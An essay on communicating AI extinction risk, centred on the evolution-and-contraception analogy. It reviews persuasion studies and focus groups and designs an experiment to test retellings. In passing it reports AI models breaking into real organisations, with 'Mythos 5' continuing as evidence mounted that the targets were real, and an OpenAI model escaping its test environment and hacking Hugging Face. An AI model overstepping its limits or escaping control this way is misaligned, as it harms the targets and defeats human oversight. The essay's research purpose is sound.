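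A story misleads its audience when the feeling it creates depends on something the speaker has no good reason to believe about AI. The anthill story is frightening largely because the engineers are so far beyond the ants. Conitzer suspects that many alignment researchers have a more modest AI in mind, perhaps one that is vastly better than people at only some things. Speakers should use the anthill story only if they expect a gap like the one between people and ants, and they should say that the gap is an assumption.

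Speakers can also mislead by avoiding questions. *Simpler explanations of AGI risk* gives mostly considerate advice: be patient, avoid condescension and don't press for agreement on the spot. But it also warns speakers not to get dragged into details, such as what "smarter" means. A listener who has just heard that something smarter will treat her like an extinct species is entitled to an answer to that question.

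One way to check a choice of comparison is to imagine explaining it to the listener. It would sound fine to say that you left out birth control because people cheer for the humans, which has nothing to do with AI, but not that you chose the chimpanzee because a retriever would have reassured the listener.

Real incidents need the same care. If a speaker says that AI models broke into real organizations but omits that their instructions described a simulation, the models sound as if they set out to commit a crime. Mentioning the instructions but not that Mythos 5 carried on as evidence mounted that the targets were real makes the incident sound like a purely technical fault.

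## Is there evidence that one version works better?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on the contraception analogy, so there is no direct evidence that the role swap, the junk-food version or any other retelling works better than the standard story. Researchers have tested other arguments about AI risk, including a few that resemble parts of the analogy. They usually find that reading about the danger makes people somewhat more concerned, but they have had much more difficulty showing that one text does this better than another.

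### Ten arguments and a text about music

Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran an early test in 2024. They summarised ten arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence and polled about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main round. Grace describes the results in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Participants estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or "substantially" disempower it, read one argument, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the chance again. For comparison, some people read a text presented as being about a threat to humanity, but its only argument was that AI might contribute a lot to music.

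None of the summaries in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* mentions contraception. The closest is "powerful black boxes", the argument that developers make AI by repeatedly modifying random systems towards the behaviour they want, and so don't understand how the finished systems work. The argument in "competent non-aligned agents" is that people won't find out how to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare. "Second species" compares AI's rise to how humans came to dominate other animals.

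The black-box argument did about as badly as the music text at raising people's estimates. The other two were in the middle. The arguments that did best didn't depend on an AI having goals of its own. They were about people using AI to impose their own vision of the future, dangerous new tools, and events moving too fast for humans to make decisions.

This ranking is weak evidence, and Grace herself calls the poll "small and scrappy". In the main round, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and the rest didn't change them. The average rise for the real arguments was about 1.3 percentage points. If the eleven texts had equal numbers of readers, each had about 45, of whom perhaps nine raised their estimates.

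The ratings are even harder to interpret. The music text was rated third most compelling of the eleven but was third worst at raising estimates. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* suggested that people may have rated it highly because it was a good argument about music. The argument that was worst at raising estimates cited expert opinion. Another commenter pointed out that it gave an expert estimate of around 5%, which would lower the estimates of people who had started higher. The average starting estimate was 24%.

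In an earlier round, Grace and Young listed counterarguments under each argument, and only 7 people raised their estimates while 21 lowered them. When the counterarguments were removed, estimates rose on balance. This is a bad sign for the contraception analogy, because listeners such as Patel and Mounk came up with counterarguments on their own.

### Concern rises whatever people read

An older experiment showed a similar pattern. In Slate Star Codex's *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, readers of four essays on AI risk ended up significantly more concerned than readers of a control text, but the differences between the essays were not significant.

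Noah Wilson (2025) got much the same result from 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family and 80 recruited through Prolific, a service for online studies. Each person read one of four short texts, and 79% said afterwards that they were more concerned. A story about gradually losing control to AI scored highest, and an explanation of how AI takes its goals literally scored lowest. But differences this large would turn up about 18% of the time even if all four texts worked equally well.

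One of Wilson's texts seems to be the closest thing to a role swap that anyone has tested. It adapts an example from Cotra, in which a child who has inherited a company must hire an adult to run it and can't easily tell which candidates are trustworthy. The reader is in the employer's place from the start, with a lot to lose. Of its 25 readers, 52% said they had become moderately or much more concerned. This is weak evidence because there was no comparison group that read something unrelated, and people who have just read a warning may feel they are supposed to be worried.

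*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of the audience at a Harvard event where Soares spoke for 13 minutes, took challenges from Kestin for 35, and then answered questions. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 33% raised their estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or something similarly bad, and 7% lowered it. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Newcomers shifted most, with nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raising their estimates and none lowering them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them.

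The respondents had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they answered the second survey just after hearing its co-author. Kestin and Soares acknowledge both problems. They also had no control group and didn't ask about particular examples, so if Soares brought up birth control, as he often does, nobody can tell whether it helped.

### Jobs, victims and a real break-in

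*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) compared subjects rather than explanations. The researchers showed 1,063 Americans messages about six kinds of AI risk, four messages at a time, and asked them to pick the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. The researchers conclude that campaigners should talk about harms people can relate to their own lives.

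Their method only ranks messages against each other, so a message can come last and still worry people. They also didn't test any analogies or check what readers had understood. Each theme had just three messages, and one unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that a better story about evolution will stir the general public.

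Campaigners may not have to choose between warning about present harms and warning about future ones. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, showed news headlines to 10,800 people across three experiments. Headlines about AI catastrophe did not make people less alert to the harms AI is already causing.

Describing a victim also seems to help. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* (2024) reports an experiment led by Tabi Ward, in which 1,794 people read short stories about harms such as deepfakes and abusive chatbots. Every story raised concern, but stories about an individual victim raised significantly more than stories that gave statistics. The standard contraception story includes no victim or statistics. Ward's result gives some support for describing who would get hurt when retelling it, though none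 of the stories tested involved evolution or an AI with unintended goals.

The research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. Participants used a dial to record their reactions as they listened to a message. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the first script justified fear of catastrophe by quoting warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script instead described how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Fears that had sounded speculative in July now seemed plausible to both groups.

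The incident probably explains much of the improvement, but the second script also differed in other ways. For example, it included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and participants responded by bringing up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. In most such stories the audience sides with the people against the machine, so a real incident may help by reminding listeners of them. The groups didn't hear any version of the evolution story, and focus groups can't show how large an effect would be in the wider public.

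### Tests of metaphor and wording

The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, has shown that researchers can test AI metaphors properly. In interviews, it tried out seven ways to explain bias in AI, including comparisons to steroids, a telescope and a rigged game. It then tested various messages in three survey experiments with 7,867 American adults. According to FrameWorks Institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), participants either read a short message for at least 30 seconds or went straight to the questions, which measured their understanding of AI and their support for policies.

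FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends saying that AI "echoes" or "amplifies" society's biases. Comparing AI to an amplifier helped people understand that AI is not inherently objective. These metaphors explain how a system picks up something bad from its data, a problem related to misalignment, but they don't cover a system that acquires goals nobody intended.

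FrameWorks also found that some focus-group participants stopped worrying about an AI takeover once they read that AI has no consciousness. The institute counts this as a success because it regards the fear as a misconception that distracts from bias. Yudkowsky would count it as a failure because he thinks an AI can be dangerous without being conscious. People who disagree about AI will therefore disagree about which messages work, unless they first agree on what a message should do.

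If listeners dislike evolution because speakers describe it as wanting things, it might also help to tell the same story in more neutral language. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a similar change in descriptions of AI. Most of their 815 participants read articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Half of these articles used human terms, such as saying that models "think", and the other half avoided them. The wording made little or no difference to most of the views the researchers measured, including whether humans risk losing control of AI.

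A further 97 people read three articles that explicitly warned of catastrophe. Afterwards, they had a lower opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing, but the evidence was too weak to show whether their views on loss of control had changed. Those views matter most to someone telling the contraception story. Since three articles did not clearly shift them, a two-sentence story about birth control may not shift them much either.

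### What communicators advise

Organisations that campaign on AI risk publish advice on how to talk about it, based more on experience and judgment than on experiments. The Center for AI Safety's *How to discuss AI Risks* tells speakers to start from shared values, avoid jargon and talk about "keeping AIs under human control" instead of "AI alignment". It also tells them to listen first, which is sensible for anyone using the contraception analogy, because a speaker who has listened is less likely to mistake an objection about evolution for sympathy with AI.

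ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* recommends comparisons from engineering. It says early nuclear scientists planned for containment and cooling before they switched their reactors on, because it is too late to add basic safety features once a reactor is running. Listeners side with the designers at once, because nobody wants a reactor to breach its containment. But a reactor has no goals, so the comparison leaves out how training could produce unwanted ones.

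ControlAI also suggests quoting industry leaders and prominent scientists, though the evidence for that is mixed. Expert opinion came last in Grace and Young's test, and quotations from company leaders failed with the conservatives in the first Engagious groups. But ControlAI quotes Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, which wouldn't lower most people's estimates the way a figure of 5% might.

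J Bostock (2024) argues in *The Best Lay Argument is not a Simple English Yud Essay* ("Yud" is Yudkowsky) that people who explain AI risk to the public tend to shorten an expert's argument when they should rebuild it. The short version keeps ideas that only an expert would recognise, or details that distract from the point. For example, Bostock's partner looked at a poster meant to explain general AI and thought it showed an AI whose job was to make chess programs.

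Two of Bostock's examples come from Grace and Young. He says the black-box summary introduces too many ideas at once, so readers will understand every word but not the sentence. He suggests saying instead that a computer learns to produce the outputs people want without being told how. He also objects to a passage on the second-species argument, where Grace and Young ask whether orangutans should have felt safe inventing humans. He would instead ask whether chimps are better off because a more intelligent species exists.

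A commenter preferred the orangutan version because its odd question makes people think about inventing something more powerful than themselves. Bostock's version is more natural, but it lacks the role swap. Another commenter, a drama teacher who also hosts trivia nights, guessed that only about 10% of the people they regularly deal with would understand Bostock's examples after reading them for 20 seconds.

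Bostock suggests that speakers check an explanation before using it by imagining how a listener who had understood it would summarize it. For the contraception analogy, a good summary might be "AI may not end up wanting what we train it to want." A speaker who can more easily imagine hearing "people outsmarted evolution" should change the story. Bostock says he has not rigorously tested his advice, and speakers may be too generous when they imagine the answer. An experiment could ask real listeners for their summaries.

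### The missing experiment

In a basic test, researchers would randomly give each participant one of four texts: the standard story, the role swap, the junk-food version, or a plain explanation with no analogy. All four should be about the same length and end with the same sentence about how a misaligned AI could hurt people. Otherwise the role swap might do better just because it mentions the danger.

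Participants would first write down the point of the text in their own words, before other questions could give the answer away. Graders who don't know which text a participant read would check whether the summary includes the idea that training a system for a goal doesn't guarantee it will have that goal. People can copy a sentence without understanding it, so participants should then apply the idea to a new case, such as the program trained in mazes with only red doors.

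To test for sympathy, researchers could then ask whether it was good that humans departed from what evolution selected for, and whether it would be good if an AI departed from its developers' aims. Only people who say yes to both can be having the sympathy response. Researchers should also ask them why, since a few may be successionists who had made up their minds years earlier.

In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely US voters, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. With agreement already that high, answers to this question can't differ much depending on which story people hear. To measure worry about loss of control, it would be better to ask people how likely they think it is, on a scale from 0 to 100, that humans will lose the ability to correct or stop AI.

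The number of participants depends on how small a difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose 40% of people can state the point after the standard story and 50% can after the role swap. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one. These choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula for the size of each group:

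*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384

A slightly more exact formula gives 388, so each group needs about 390 people and the whole experiment about 1,560. With Wilson's 25 people per group, researchers would detect the same difference only about one time in nine.

Some refinements would require more participants. Comparing the standard story with three alternatives creates three chances of a false positive. If researchers correct for this by dividing the 5% threshold for a false positive by three, they need about 520 people per group. Without that correction, telling 40% from 45% would take about 1,530 per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample needed. The sympathy response may also be much rarer than 40%, but about 435 people per group would be enough to detect a retelling that cut it from 10% to 5%.

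None of this would be expensive. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 responses. At that rate, 1,560 responses would cost about $2,450, although a longer survey would presumably cost more per person.

### Scoring understanding and worry separately

A speaker might be tempted to call the most frightening version the best. But people can understand the story without becoming more worried, and they can become more worried without understanding it:

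| | More worried | No more worried |
|---|---|---|
| Understood the point | "It may not want what we train it to want, and that scares me." | "True, but developers can test for that." |
| Missed the point | "So AI will evolve and wipe us out." | "So evolution is against the pill?" |

The person who mentions testing has understood the analogy but disagrees about something else. If researchers measured only worry, they would conclude that the story failed with this person and succeeded with the one who expects AI to evolve. That second person may also stop worrying on hearing that AI doesn't have children, because they never learned the actual reason for concern.

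Sympathy also needs its own score, because someone who says "It may go its own way, and good for it" would pass the comprehension test. If the role swap works as intended, it should reduce answers like this even if comprehension stays the same.

Researchers should also keep participants who misunderstood the text in the analysis. Hou and colleagues dropped those who answered fewer than seven of nine reading questions correctly, which was reasonable because they wanted to know how wording affects people who have read the articles. In an experiment on the analogy, the same rule would hide differences in how well people understood each version. If the standard story confused half its readers and the role swap confused a tenth, dropping the confused readers would leave only those who understood, and the role swap would seem to have no advantage. The remaining groups might also differ in other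 ways, since only the most attentive readers would have understood the more confusing story. An attention check is still useful, but it should ask about something unrelated to the point of the text.
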